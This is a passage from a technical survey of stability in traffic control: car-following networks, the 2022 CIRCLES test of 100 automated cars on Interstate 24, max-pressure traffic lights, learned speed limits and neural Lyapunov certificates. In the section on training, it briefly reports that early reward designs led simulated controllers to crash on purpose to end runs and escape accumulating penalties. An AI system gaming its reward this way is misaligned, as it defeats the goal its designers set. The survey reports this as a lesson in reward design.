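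Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Benchmarking Tesla's Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*. They drove a Tesla Model Y with Autopilot, the company's simpler assistance system, on roads in four Wisconsin cities and fitted a car-following formula to the recordings. They focused on junctions and found that the car follows more closely and more smoothly there than elsewhere, so a single set of constants does not describe even one car on one software version. *SSP-DMGTimeNet* (September 2026), a paper on predicting the paths of cars in a line, still relied on earlier road tests to state that some production systems amplify disturbances.

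### Replacing a neural network with a linear formula

Fitting the cruise-control formula to a neural network assumes that the network has the same form as the formula, which it may not. In *On the string stability of neural network-based car-following models*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) instead approximate the network itself with a smooth function and judge its string stability from that function's slopes in steady states. Wang and colleagues later did the same with their own network.

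The method also covers networks with a memory, which react to a series of past measurements. Such a network has a separate slope for each past value of the gap, its own speed and the leader's speed. In a regular rhythm of frequency ω, a measurement from t seconds ago is the present one shifted by the angle ω·t. The slopes can therefore be added up with these shifts into three complex numbers, A for the gap, B for the car's own speed and C for the leader's speed. The disturbance gain is then

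gain = |A + iω·C| / |A − ω² − iω·B|

For a rule without memory or delay, A, B and C are plain constants and this reduces to the gain in the worked example.

Zhang and colleagues applied their method to two published networks, one with memory and one without, and in both cases the result matched the simulations. Petersik, Panja and Dijkstra (2021), in *One-parametric bifurcation analysis of data-driven car-following models*, instead traced how the behaviour of neural car-following models changes as one setting varies. Their "equation-free" method needs only the output of simulations.

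Zhou and colleagues think this method may give wrong results because it relies on a linear approximation. For example, suppose a network behaves near its steady state like the stable rule in the worked example, with k1 = 0.1, k2 = 0.5 and a time gap of 2 s. The sum in the condition is then 2.4, so the network is stable according to the linear analysis. But if the network reacts only half as strongly to large speed differences, as though k2 were 0.25, the sum falls to 1.4 and large disturbances grow.

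The linear analysis can also be too pessimistic. If the network does not respond to very small speed differences, its slope there is zero and the sum is only 0.4. The analysis then classifies it as unstable, although larger disturbances may shrink until they are too small to matter. The same problem arises with hand-written rules. Zhou, Dong and Zhu warn in *Applicability of Transfer Function to Disturbance Growth Estimation and Traffic Stability* that the analysis assumes small, long-wave disturbances and can misjudge stability for other kinds.

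Two matching case studies are not enough to answer the objection, so anyone who uses the method should also simulate larger disturbances. If the network is secret, outsiders would first have to train a substitute on recorded drives, and their conclusion would then depend on two approximations.

### Why a passed test proves less than a failed one

A single test in which a slowdown grows along a line of cars shows that these cars can amplify disturbances under those conditions, without a fitted formula or any assumption about the software. A test in which the slowdown shrinks supports stability only for the speeds, gap settings and disturbances tested. Makridis and colleagues found that the systems' behaviour also varied with the weather, the shape of the road, and the size and type of the disturbance, so testers would have to cover many combinations.

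The method's precision is also limited. In the worked example, a speed variation of 5 km/h grows by 0.7%, or 0.01 m/s, per car, which is about a tenth of the error in even the best of Gunter and colleagues' fits. This did not matter for the 2018 models, which were far from stable, but the same method could not show whether a much better car was just inside or just outside the stability limit. A long line of identical cars would give a clearer answer, but few research groups can assemble one.

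Outside measurements also cannot easily show which part of a car is at fault. Commercial systems have a planner that chooses the path and speed, and a lower level that turns the plan into throttle and braking. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues studied the lower level in *Significance of low-level control to string stability under adaptive cruise control* by reading the code of openpilot, an open-source driving system, which outsiders cannot do with a closed system.

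A measurement applies only to the software version tested. Tesla's system went from version 12 in 2024 to version 14, which drives more smoothly and less often prompts the driver to intervene. Neither improvement shows whether the system's disturbance gain rose or fell, so a stability test of version 12 would have to be repeated on version 14.

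## One hundred automated cars on a Nashville motorway

In November 2022, researchers put 100 partly automated cars into the morning rush hour on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee, to find out whether a small share of controlled cars could smooth the waves in ordinary motorway traffic. The CIRCLES consortium, which ran the test, grew out of the teams behind the Arizona ring experiment and the Flow software. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the largest open-road test of this kind.

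The cars controlled only their speed, and people steered them. The team hired more than 150 drivers, assigned each one a lane and a route, and trained them to switch on the controller whenever they were in that lane. All 100 cars were to be on the road by 7:30 a.m. and keep circling for about two hours. The controllers operated only westbound, the direction of the morning congestion.

The team first considered a single loop for all the cars, but expected it to overload an exit and possibly back traffic up onto the motorway. So they split the fleet between two overlapping routes. Even cars that drive smoothly can cause a jam if they all take the same exit.

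### Target speeds from a central server

The control system had two layers. The Speed Planner, a program on a central server, calculated a target speed for each lane and stretch of road and sent it to the cars over the mobile network. A controller in each car then determined how the car used that target.

The planner combined two sources of data. The traffic-data company INRIX supplied an average speed for each stretch of about 800 m, updated every minute but about three minutes old. Lee and colleagues cite measured delays of three to five minutes, and sometimes ten. The test cars also reported their own speed and position every second with almost no delay. Their reports applied to a single lane, whereas INRIX averaged over all lanes.

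A stop-and-go wave travels backward 0.5 to 1 km in three minutes, so the INRIX data could place it about one stretch away from its true position. The planner therefore predicted current speeds from recent INRIX data and gave priority to the test cars' reports where available.

The planner then set the target speed at each point to the average speed over a certain distance ahead. Suppose this distance is 1 km, and traffic moves at 60 km/h for the first 500 m and at 20 km/h for the next 500 m. The target is then 40 km/h, so the car slows down early and opens a gap that can absorb the wave. If the planner found a standing bottleneck, it also slowed the cars in a buffer zone upstream. Reinforcement learning produced this part of the plan, so both layers contained a learned rule.

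### Control through the cruise-control buttons

Of the 100 cars, 97 were Nissan Rogues, and the rest were Toyota RAV4s and Cadillac XT5s. Manufacturers do not disclose what most signals inside a car mean, so the team had to decode them for each model. The team could not read the radar data on every model.

On the Toyotas, the researchers could command the acceleration directly. They wrote a rule by hand that calculates three accelerations and applies the lowest. One steers the car towards its target speed, one anticipates what the car ahead will do, and one keeps the car below a safe speed:

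safe speed² = 2 · a · (gap − s0) + (a / a_lead) · (speed of the car ahead)²

Here a and a_lead are the maximum braking rates of the car and the one ahead, and s0 is a minimum distance. If both cars can brake at up to 5 m/s², the gap exceeds s0 by 10 m, and the car ahead is travelling at 10 m/s, the safe speed is about 14 m/s. Direct control of this kind also overrides acceleration commands from the car's own safety systems, so the team had to add separate protection against rear-end collisions.

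The Rogues did not accept such commands, so the team built a circuit board that imitated presses of the cruise-control buttons on the steering wheel. Through it, a small computer could raise or lower the set speed in steps of 1 or 5 mph (1.6 or 8 km/h) and choose a time gap of about 1.2, 1.5 or 2 s. The factory cruise control still drove the car, kept its distance and reacted when another car cut in.

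The learned controller on the Rogues received only one signal about the car ahead, which showed whether there was one within about 80 m. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) explains that the team left out the gap to that car and its speed so that the controller could run on as many car models as possible.

This arrangement was safer than direct control but left the learned controller less influence. The set speed is only an upper limit, so when the car ahead is slower, the factory system follows it at the chosen gap. Gunter and colleagues found that the factory systems they tested amplified disturbances. If the Rogue's system does too, the learned controller can damp a wave only by setting a speed below what the car ahead allows, as FollowerStopper did.

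### Training on recorded drives

The team trained its controllers on recordings of real drives, without simulating the whole motorway. Lee and colleagues report 60 westbound speed recordings, totalling 8.8 hours, from an instrumented car on a 14.5 km section of Interstate 24. In the single-lane simulation, a lead car replays part of a recording, followed by one automated car and then 24 simulated human drivers. The automated car learns to absorb the leader's speed changes before they reach the drivers behind.

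The simulated human drivers follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula, with constants that make waves grow in dense traffic. According to the stability condition for smooth rules, the constants Jang and colleagues list make traffic unstable below about 20 m/s. At 10 m/s, each driver amplifies slow oscillations by up to about 1%, which compounds to roughly 25% over 24 cars. The benefit of an automated car in this simulation therefore depends on how unstable the researchers made the human drivers.

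The controller on the Rogues takes in the car's speed, the planner's target, the signal for a car ahead, the current cruise-control settings and a short history of its own driving. Its reward at each step is

reward = 1 − c1 · acceleration² − c2 · (speed − target speed)² − c3 · fuel use − c4 · (1 if the gap is too short or too long, otherwise 0)

The constants c1 to c4 set the weight of each penalty. Fuel use is an average over the automated car and the cars behind it, so a controller does not score well if it saves fuel for its own car by making the cars behind burn more.

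The team needed several attempts to find a suitable reward. The first version penalised only the automated car's fuel use and acceleration. The simulated cars learned to crash, because penalties accumulated with every second of driving and a crash ended the run. A second version, which added a penalty for gaps outside the allowed range, still produced crashes and very large gaps, and most of the controllers trained with it increased fuel use. The crashes stopped when the researchers counted the fuel use of the whole line of cars and let the simulation run for longer. The controller then kept the largest gap it could, so they added a small penalty for large gaps.

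The final controller consists of two networks, one for speeds below 60 mph (97 km/h) and one for speeds above. The low-speed network was much better at damping waves, but on a free-flowing road it cut the average speed by more than a quarter in simulation.

### Limits on the learned controller

The team used safeguards as well as training to keep the cars safe. The learned controller acted through the factory cruise control, so it could not command acceleration directly. The software kept each set speed between 15 mph below and 5 mph above the car's average speed over the last second, and within an overall range of 20 to 73 mph (32 to 117 km/h). Drivers could take over, and outside the motorway the system returned to ordinary cruise control. Like other checks on a single car, these limits do not ensure that traffic waves shrink.

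Test drives revealed faults that could not have appeared in the simulation. The software originally detected westbound cars by checking whether their latitude was increasing. In standstill traffic, which the controller was designed for, small errors in the satellite position could make the latitude appear to fall, and the software then wrongly concluded that the car was not westbound. The team later had the software compare each position with a road map and determine the direction from the ten most recent comparisons.

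### Fuel savings in simulation

The project's best-known figure, fuel savings of over 15% when 4% of cars are automated, comes from simulating a different controller. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) trained a network that sets acceleration directly from inputs that include the gap to the car ahead and that car's speed. They trained it on four recorded drives and tested it on six others, each with a line of 200 cars.

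On the drive with the strongest waves, distance per unit of fuel rose by 20% without lane changes and by 15.4% with them. The 15.4% rise means the traffic burned about 13% less fuel per mile, but traffic flow also fell by 5%. On the other five drives, distance per unit of fuel rose by only 6 to 9% when other cars could change lanes.

Jang and colleagues tested the Rogues' controller in three simulated situations, again with 4% of the cars automated. The table compares the results with those for traffic made up only of simulated human drivers. The ranges in the table cover two versions of the Speed Planner.

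| Situation | Fuel per km | Traffic flow | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-and-go waves | 17–23% lower | 2–3% higher | 2% lower |
| Bottleneck | 3% lower | 15% higher | 9% higher |
| Free-flowing traffic | almost unchanged | about 2% higher | almost unchanged |

These results were good enough for their purpose of choosing between controllers. They are a weak forecast of performance on the road, because the first two rows each use a single lead trajectory. The simulated cruise control was also based on measurements of a different car, a Nissan Leaf, and the researchers assumed that it was close enough to the systems in the test fleet.

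### A motorway that records every car

The team chose this road because of I-24 MOTION, a system of 276 cameras on tall roadside poles that films about 6.8 km of the motorway. The system made its debut at the time of the test. Tennessee's transport department developed it to understand how interactions between individual vehicles create large-scale traffic patterns, according to *Real-World Deployment and Assessment* (2025), a study of learned speed limits on the same road.

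Software detects each vehicle in the video, estimates its type and dimensions, and follows it from camera to camera. Ten servers split this work without passing tracking data to one another, so a full journey is recorded in at least ten pieces, and bridges can cause further breaks. A second program joins the pieces and adjusts each path so that its speed and acceleration are physically plausible.

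I-24 MOTION let researchers observe thousands of drivers who had no part in the experiment, as well as their own cars. In earlier motorway tests, researchers could usually measure only their own cars. Tests on a ring or in a short line allow them to measure every car, but don't include ordinary traffic.

### Two mornings in November

Lee and colleagues divided the road and the morning into boxes of 200 m by 10 seconds and estimated the fuel that all vehicles in each box used per metre. They calculated it from each vehicle's speed, its acceleration and the slope of the road, using simplified models of six vehicle types. On flat roads, the models agree to within 4% with the detailed simulation from which the team derived them. But fuel use depends strongly on acceleration, which the cameras do not measure directly. *Validation and Calibration of Energy Models with Real Vehicle Data* (2025)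 notes that the project's energy results rely heavily on these models, and compares the models with real vehicles on a test stand.

The published comparison covers two days. The controllers were active 38% of the time on Wednesday 16 November and 78% on Thursday. The share rose because the drivers had become more comfortable with the controllers and the cars received traffic information more reliably. If the fleet made up 4% of the traffic, as in the simulations, cars with an active controller made up only about 1.5% on Wednesday and 3% on Thursday.

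Waves crossed the road on both days and raised fuel use wherever they passed. Lee and colleagues had not expected so few cars to remove them, and write only that the cars may have helped. They point to a large area of high fuel use at about 8:25 on Wednesday, where every controller was off. Thursday had no such group of inactive cars and no similarly large area of high fuel use. They also describe a wave on Wednesday that shrank when it met two active cars, grew when it met four inactive ones, and shrank again when it met several active cars.

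The wave is the more interesting observation because it can be compared with itself on the same morning. But waves also grow and shrink without automated cars, and the researchers picked this example after looking at the data. The area of high fuel use is weaker evidence. It lay between 5 and 6.5 km along the road, which climbs between 5 and 6 km, and the climb increases fuel use on any day. Drivers may also have switched off their controllers because the traffic was already bad.

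Ordinary differences between days could easily hide an effect of this size or be mistaken for one. *Scalable analysis of stop-and-go waves* (2024) lists average speeds on the same road for six weekdays shortly after the test. They ranged from 44 to 62 km/h, and rose from 48 to 62 km/h between a Thursday and the following Friday. The cars may also have run different software on the two November days, because the modular design let the team choose a controller using results less than 24 hours old.

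The project aimed to improve energy efficiency by at least 10%. If fuel use varies from day to day as much as those six average speeds, a comparison would need about 40 days with the controllers and 40 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% saving. Detecting a 5% saving would take more than 150 days of each. Recordings long enough to serve as a baseline now exist. *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing* (2026) uses nine weeks of weekday rush hours from 2024, excluding light-traffic holidays and days with major incidents. It estimates how much smoothing could save but doesn't measure what the 2022 fleet saved.

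A better experiment would switch the controllers on and off at random times within each morning, which would remove most of the variation between days. Researchers could also compare the cars just behind an active controller with cars elsewhere on the road at the same time. Drivers decided when to use the controller, so the researchers would have to account for that.

The single-car trial by Hayat and colleagues, part of the same test, produced clearer results. The cameras showed smaller speed oscillations behind the car, but its controller was hand-written, so the trial is not evidence about the learned one.

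### What the team could prove

The project produced proofs about its traffic models. Lee and colleagues describe, for example, a proof that their equations for a mix of automated and human-driven cars have exactly one solution. Another proof shows that a simpler set of equations describes the traffic correctly as the number of human drivers becomes very large. These results justify using the models to design controllers, but they do not show that disturbances shrink when the learned controller is driving.

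Jang and colleagues rely on simulation and test drives for the learned controller itself. The slope calculation that worked for other networks does not apply directly, because the controller's output changes in steps. A small change in speed often leaves the cruise-control settings unchanged, but crossing 60 mph switches the controller to a different network. A proof would also have to cover Nissan's cruise control, whose rule is secret, and a planner that reacts to traffic data several minutes old. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that combining modules simply because their inputs and outputs match can cause stability problems.

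The planner also made the traffic only partly self-organising. The cars did not communicate with one another, and each made its own decisions from second to second, but they took their target speeds from one server that had information about the whole road. In simulation, the controller of Lichtlé and colleagues kept most of its benefit without the planner. On the drive with the strongest waves, the gain in distance per unit of fuel fell from 20% to 17%. But the controller on the Rogues probably depended more on the server because, unlike the simulated one, it could not see the car ahead.

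A shared planner can coordinate cars that are kilometres apart, but a fault in it can affect all of them at once. If it wrongly reported a jam, every car that followed the target could slow down to 20 mph on an open motorway while staying within the limits on its set speed. Those limits apply to each car separately, regardless of what the other 99 are doing.

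## Traffic lights with a stability proof and learned speed limits without one

The Nashville cars took their target speeds from a central server, and nobody could prove that they would calm the traffic. For traffic lights, researchers have proved that one well-known rule keeps queues bounded across the whole network. Under this rule, each junction sets its own lights based on nearby queues. The proof depends on exactly how the rule chooses the lights, so it does not extend to signals or speed limits that a neural network controls.

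### Lights that coordinate without communicating

*Self-Organizing Traffic Lights* (Gershenson, 2008) simulates a street grid in which no light receives information from any other. While a light is red, it adds the number of approaching cars to a running total at every time step. When the total reaches a threshold, 41 in the main runs, the light turns green. A single car therefore waits up to 41 steps, but a group of eight waits at most six. Lone cars wait until others join them, and the groups that form often turn the next light green before they reach it.

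The gaps between groups leave room for crossing traffic. Once Gershenson added a minimum green time, the grid sometimes settled into a pattern in which no group ever had to stop. This emergent pattern is useful, but it depended on the simulated grid, where cars that left at one edge returned at the opposite one. When the grid was very full, the basic version often deadlocked. A version that avoids splitting groups failed when a waiting group reached back to the previous junction. Gershenson ran one simulation for each number of cars and gave no proof.

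### Junctions that work alone and fail together

Lämmer and Helbing (2008), in *Self-Control of Traffic Lights and Vehicle Flows in Urban Road Networks*, show that a traffic light rule that works at one junction can fail in a network. Keeping a light green until the queue has cleared works well at an isolated junction of two streets. When two such junctions were joined in a simulation, the queues grew without limit. The lights kept extending the green for streets that had already cleared, while too few cars reached the other streets. Similarly, cars that are locally stable can form a line that is string unstable.

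Lämmer and Helbing's own rule gives green to the street with the highest priority:

priority = expected cars / (switching time + penalty for switching back + green time needed)

Suppose a side street has a green light and four cars left, which need 8 s to clear. Its priority is 4 / 8 = 0.5. A two-lane main street has 12 cars waiting, which need 12 s of green, plus 5 s for switching and a penalty of, say, 3 s. The main street's priority is 12 / 20 = 0.6, so the light switches and the four cars have to wait.

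In simulations of a single junction, this rule worked well in light traffic but failed when the arriving cars needed more than about 60% of the junction's time, because the side streets got too little green time. Lämmer and Helbing therefore added a supervisory rule. A street joins a list when too many cars are waiting on it, and the light serves the listed streets in order until each has cleared or used up its maximum green time. The supervisory rule alone produced longer queues than a fixed timetable, but the two rules together produced shorter queues at every traffic level and also stabilised the two joined junctions.

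The rule has a stability condition. If every street is to get green about once every T seconds, T must be at least the total switching time divided by the share of time that arriving cars do not need. With four streets, 5 s of switching for each and T = 120 s, the cars may need up to 83% of the time. Lämmer and Helbing write only that their control "should" stabilise a network under this condition, and they assume that no queue blocks the junction behind it.

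### How max-pressure control works

Max-pressure control of traffic lights has a full stability proof. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues (2012) and Varaiya (2013) independently adapted it from a 1992 method for routing data through radio networks. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (Al Asif, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes the rule and about 15 years of work on it.

A movement is one way through a junction, such as straight on from south to north, and a phase is a set of movements that get green together. The controller calculates

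weight of a movement = its queue − the average queue its cars will join next

pressure of a phase = sum of (weight · discharge rate) over its movements

It then gives green to the phase with the highest pressure and repeats the calculation after a fixed interval.

Suppose half of the northbound cars will go straight at the next junction, where 16 cars are waiting to do the same. A quarter will turn left, joining a queue of 24, and a quarter will turn right, joining a queue of 8. The average queue they will join is 0.5·16 + 0.25·24 + 0.25·8 = 16 cars. The table gives made-up numbers for all four movements, each of which can let through 0.5 cars per second.

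| Movement | Queue here | Average queue ahead | Weight | Weight · 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northbound | 20 | 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Southbound | 14 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Eastbound | 12 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| Westbound | 6 | 5 | 1 | 0.5 |

The north–south phase has a pressure of 4 and the east–west phase a pressure of 5. East–west traffic gets the green light, although only 18 cars are waiting east–west and 34 north–south. Most of the north–south cars would only move from one long queue to another.

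### Why the queues stay bounded

According to Varaiya's theorem, max-pressure control keeps the long-run average of all queues bounded whenever some control could do so with capacity to spare. Suppose 600 cars an hour arrive on one street of a junction and 900 on the other, and each street can discharge 1,800 an hour during green. The first street needs a third of the green time and the other needs half, 83% in total, so the theorem applies. If the 900 rose to 1,300, the streets would need 106%, and no control could keep the queues bounded. The controller does not need to know the arrival rates.

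The proof uses the sum of the squares of all queue lengths as its certificate. When a car moves from a queue of x cars to a queue of y cars, the sum changes by

(x − 1)² − x² + (y + 1)² − y² = −2·(x − y) + 2

An eastbound car in the example has a weight of 9, so sending it on lowers the sum by 16 on average. In general, each car lowers the sum by 2 less than twice its weight, so the phase with the highest pressure lowers the sum fastest when queues are long. Each weight belongs to only one junction, so the network gets the largest possible reduction if every junction picks its own best phase, without any coordination. This is why a rule that each junction applies separately can come with a stability proof for the whole network.

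Arriving cars raise the sum again. But if there is capacity to spare, some fixed timetable would discharge every queue slightly faster than it fills, and under that timetable the sum would fall whenever queues were long. Apart from a limited error, max-pressure control lowers the sum at least as fast as the timetable, so its sum falls too. *C-MP* (2024), which proves stability for a version that favours moving groups of cars, splits the change in the sum into two parts and bounds each. The result has the form

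expected change in the sum ≤ k − ε · |X|

where |X| is the square root of the sum, and k and ε are positive constants. Once |X| exceeds k/ε, the sum falls on average, and the long-run average of |X| cannot exceed k/ε. With less spare capacity ε is smaller, so the bound rises steeply as demand approaches the limit.

*Back-pressure traffic signal control with unknown routing rates* (2014) extends the theorem to networks where cars can enter and leave at any junction, using a sum that can weight each queue differently. *Blue Phase* (2018) adds phases that only automated cars may use, and Al Asif and colleagues report that this version is also provably stable in its traffic model.

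### What happens when a street is full

The original theorem uses a simplified model of traffic in which cars reach the next queue instantly and each turning direction has its own queue. It also assumes that switching the lights takes no time and that the average shares of cars turning left and right are known and never change. Researchers have since proved stability for some versions that include switching time. The fixed turning shares are harder to defend, because drivers change their routes to avoid a jam.

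The most serious assumption is that queues have unlimited space. A 300-metre lane holds about 40 waiting cars if each takes up 7.5 m. An average queue of 400 cars would satisfy the theorem, but a real queue would block the junction behind it long before reaching that length, and gridlock can follow. The proof then fails because it assumes that a green light always lets cars through.

One full lane can cause this problem. Suppose 20 cars are waiting to go straight on, and the street ahead has a full left-turn lane with 40 cars and two empty lanes. If a quarter of the cars will turn left, the average queue ahead is 10 and the weight is also 10, so this movement may well get green. But as soon as the car at the front needs the full lane, it blocks everyone behind it. Al Asif and colleagues saw this happen in their simulation.

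Several versions of the rule account for street length, for example by dividing each queue by the number of cars the street can hold. This discourages the controller from sending cars into a full street, but the stability proof does not always hold after the change. *Position weighted backpressure intersection control for urban networks* (2018) proves stability for streets of limited length inside the network by giving more weight to cars near the junction. It still assumes that the roads leading into the network can hold any number of cars, so the theorem now shows that the number waiting on those roads stays bounded. *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks* (2022) combines max-pressure control with perimeter control, which holds cars back at the edge of a district before it becomes too full.

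Anyone who installs max-pressure control also has to settle details that the theorem leaves open. Al Asif and colleagues compared six versions on a simulated grid of 64 junctions and added the same practical rules to each, including one that stops cars from entering a full street. They found that the best interval between decisions differed between versions. They also cite a field trial in which a version based on travel times shortened journeys by 4% compared with optimised fixed timings.

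### Why learned signals do not inherit the proof

Some learned signal controllers also use pressure. PressLight (2019) trained a neural network by reinforcement learning with a reward based on pressure, and MPLight (2020) extended the method to large networks of junctions. Al Asif and colleagues point out that the stability theorem does not cover such controllers, because the neural network chooses the phase and nothing forces it to choose the one with the highest pressure.

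The proof holds only if the controller makes a good choice at every step when queues are long. A reward only shapes what the network tends to do in situations like those in its training, where long queues may be rare. Suppose a network controls the junction that needs 83% of its green time. It works well in ordinary traffic but gives 20% of the green to an empty street whenever queues are unusually long. The remaining 80% is too little, so once the queues become long they keep growing. A test in ordinary traffic would not reveal the fault.

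Developers can keep the max-pressure rule and let learning adjust only parts of it. In one such controller, LESCMP (2022), learning sets how strongly the rule weights cars by position and when it switches phases. In simulation, its delays were about 44% shorter than the position-weighted rule's, but the stability proof covers only a simpler version without the learned parts. According to Al Asif and colleagues, Zhu and Tan (2026) kept the guarantee by letting learning change only how the controller combines several kinds of pressure.

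### Learned speed limits on Interstate 24

Variable speed limits appear on electronic signs above a motorway and change with the traffic. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that these systems date from the 1960s and that most use simple hand-written rules. On 8 March 2024, a learned rule began setting the speed limits on 27 km of Interstate 24, the first time reinforcement learning with many agents controlled speed limits on a real road.

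Each of the 67 sign locations, about 800 m apart, has its own decision-making agent. All the agents use the same network. Every 30 seconds, each agent receives the traffic speed and occupancy (how densely cars fill the road) from two nearby sensors, along with the limit chosen by the next agent downstream. It then picks a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 mph (48 to 113 km/h). The agents choose in order, starting furthest downstream, so that a warning about a jam can pass back along the road.

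The researchers trained eight agents in a simulation of an 11 km stretch with a busy on-ramp. Traffic was heavy for the first hour and half as heavy for the second. The reward penalised high speed limits in congestion, and favoured a gradual slowdown before a jam and high limits on a clear road. The researchers expected low compliance on the real road, so only 5% of the simulated drivers deliberately obeyed the signs. Before the launch, they tested the network in a simulation with 34 agents, and on live sensor data without letting it control the signs.

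### Masks and corrections

US rules allow the posted speed to drop by at most 10 mph from one sign to the next where signs warn of slowing traffic. The reward encouraged the network to follow this rule but could not ensure that it did, so the researchers used action masking, which removes forbidden choices before the network picks one. If the next sign downstream shows 30 mph, the mask leaves only 30 and 40, even if the network would otherwise pick 60.

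Three further corrections can replace the network's choice:

- If the network picks 30 mph, or picks 70 mph in dense traffic, the software moves the limit closer to the measured speed.
- No sign may exceed the legal maximum for its stretch, which is 55 or 65 mph in some places.
- No single sign may show a higher limit than both of its neighbours.

These corrections come after the mask, so the mask alone does not determine the speed limits drivers see. The traffic centre's software checks the finished limits again before posting them.

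Between 8 March and 8 September 2024 the system made 34 million decisions. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment*, the later and fuller study of the system, reports how often the signs showed the network's choice without a later correction:

| Signs and time of day | Westbound | Eastbound |
|---|---|---|
| All signs, whole day | 81.3% | 87.4% |
| All signs, peak hours | 78.4% | 84.4% |
| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, whole day | 98.4% | 97.6% |
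| Signs with a 70 mph maximum, peak hours | 93.0% | 86.5% |

The figure of "up to 98%" in the study's summary leaves out the signs with a lower maximum. The peak-hour figures are more informative, because the right answer on an empty road is nearly always the maximum. All the figures count a masked choice as the network's own, so they do not show how often the mask overrode it.

### Better warnings, but no test of stability

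The researchers compared the learned rule with the latest version of the hand-written rule it had replaced, on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024. The old rule ran in the background on the same sensor data. Whenever traffic fell below 30 mph between one sign and the next, the first sign should already have shown 30. The learned rule met this standard in 88.6% of cases and the old rule would have done so in 74.4%, with almost the same share of false alarms.

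These figures are based on the detailed camera recordings from I-24 MOTION. When the researchers judged the learned rule by the same roadside sensors it used as input, its score rose to 98.0%. An operator who checks a learned system only against its own sensors can therefore greatly overestimate its performance. The learned rule also reacted faster to unexpected jams, taking less than a minute on average compared with just over two minutes for the old rule.

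The evidence on crashes is weaker. The researchers compared the year before variable limits began in June 2023 with the year after. Crashes at times when the signs showed a reduced limit, or would have shown one had they been operating, fell by 14%, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month. Crashes at other times rose by 12%, from 23.6 to 26.5 a month. The 26% reduction in the study's summary seems to come from adding these two percentages. Total crashes hardly changed, going from 42.0 to 42.3 a month, although traffic grew by 6.6%. Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier crash, halved from 7.2 to 3.6 a month. But the hand-written rule controlled the signs for more than eight months of the second year, so we can't credit any of these changes to the learned rule alone.

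The study does not report whether stop-and-go waves grew or shrank. The traffic centre required the posted limits to stay close to actual speeds so that drivers would understand them. The researchers acknowledge that this rules out more unusual designs for dissolving waves. The deployment is good evidence that a learned rule can warn drivers, but it provides little evidence about whether one can stabilise traffic.

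### What a theorem, a mask and an operating record can guarantee

Varaiya's theorem covers every pattern of arrivals within its model, including untested ones, and applies to the whole network over unlimited time. Its guarantee no longer applies where the model is inaccurate, most clearly when a street is full.

A mask works however badly the network behaves, and people can rely on the mask without understanding the network. But it can only enforce properties that software can check at the moment of a decision, such as a difference of 10 mph between two signs. Even a perfect mask can therefore permit a series of choices that together make traffic worse, as can the limits on the Nashville cars' set speeds.

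An operating record includes everything that a model leaves out, such as faulty sensors and drivers who ignore the signs. But the 34 million decisions amount to far fewer independent tests, because neighbouring signs react to the same traffic and each decision resembles the one 30 seconds earlier. Even if none of the 184 days in the six months had brought a serious failure, and each day counted as an independent test, the record would still be consistent with failures on up to 1.6% of days, or about six days a year. A software update or a change in traffic would weaken even that conclusion.

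For traffic lights, a mask could extend the theorem to a learned controller, because the inequality in the proof requires the sum of squares to fall only when queues are long. The network could choose any phase while every queue leading into its junction, and every queue its cars will join next, has fewer than 15 cars. Otherwise, the mask would allow only the phase with the highest pressure. With short queues, even the worst choice raises k by a limited amount and leaves ε unchanged. Queues would then stay bounded for the same demands as before, whatever the network had learned. Al Asif and colleagues suggest research on safety mechanisms of this kind. The guarantee would still assume unlimited queue space, and the larger k would allow longer queues than max-pressure control alone.

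## Neural controllers with a proof that disturbances do not grow

Max-pressure control has a stability proof because people could write down both the rule and its certificate, the sum of the squared queues. Since nobody can write a neural network's certificate by hand, researchers train a second network to act as the certificate and use a program to check that it has the required properties. Zhou and colleagues used this method in 2025 for lines of human-driven and automated cars, drone formations and small power grids. For the lines of cars, Zhou and colleagues prove a form of string stability when a network trained by reinforcement learning drives the automated cars.

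### A score that falls over time

The proof relies on a Lyapunov function, which gives every state of a system a score that works like energy. Friction drains the energy of a swinging pendulum, so we know, without calculating its path, that it must come to rest. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) lists the conditions: the score must be zero in the steady state and positive everywhere else, and the controller must lower it at every step.

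For a car, the steady state is the right gap at the right speed. The car's distance from that state often fails as a score because it can rise while the car is correcting itself. A car that is 5 m too far back has to drive faster for a while, so its speed error grows before its gap error shrinks. The hard part is finding a valid score, which must weigh the two errors so that the total falls even while the speed error grows.

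A single score for a line of 50 cars, with two values per car, would need 100 inputs. *Compositional Neural Certificates for Networked Dynamical Systems* (2023) instead uses a separate function for each member of a network. Zhou and colleagues do the same and add a condition that links each car's score to its neighbours' scores.

### The small-gain condition

If each car reacts only to the one ahead, the condition is

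next score ≤ a · own score + b · score of the car ahead + disturbance term

The disturbance term is proportional to the size of any outside disturbance, such as a gust of wind. The weights a and b must add up to less than 1, which engineers call a small-gain condition.

Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and the disturbance term is at most 1. If M is the highest score of any car in the line, every car's next score is at most 0.6·M + 0.3·M + 1, or 0.9·M + 1. If M starts at 100, this limit falls to 91, then to about 83, and eventually approaches 10. The limit is the same for 5 cars as for 5,000 because it does not depend on the number of cars.

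The weights also limit how a disturbance travels. Suppose that only the lead car is disturbed and its score never exceeds M. The second car's score starts at zero and can't exceed 0.75·M, because 0.6·0.75·M + 0.3·M = 0.75·M. The limit falls by another quarter with each car after that.

If b is 0.45 instead, the weights add up to 1.05 and the car fails the test. The upper limit for the second car is now 1.125·M, and the limit grows more than tenfold over 20 cars. But the actual scores may be far lower, and a different score function might give weights that pass, so failing the test does not show that the line is unstable. *Small gain theorems for large scale systems* (2009) notes that most results of this kind give conditions that are sufficient but not necessary.

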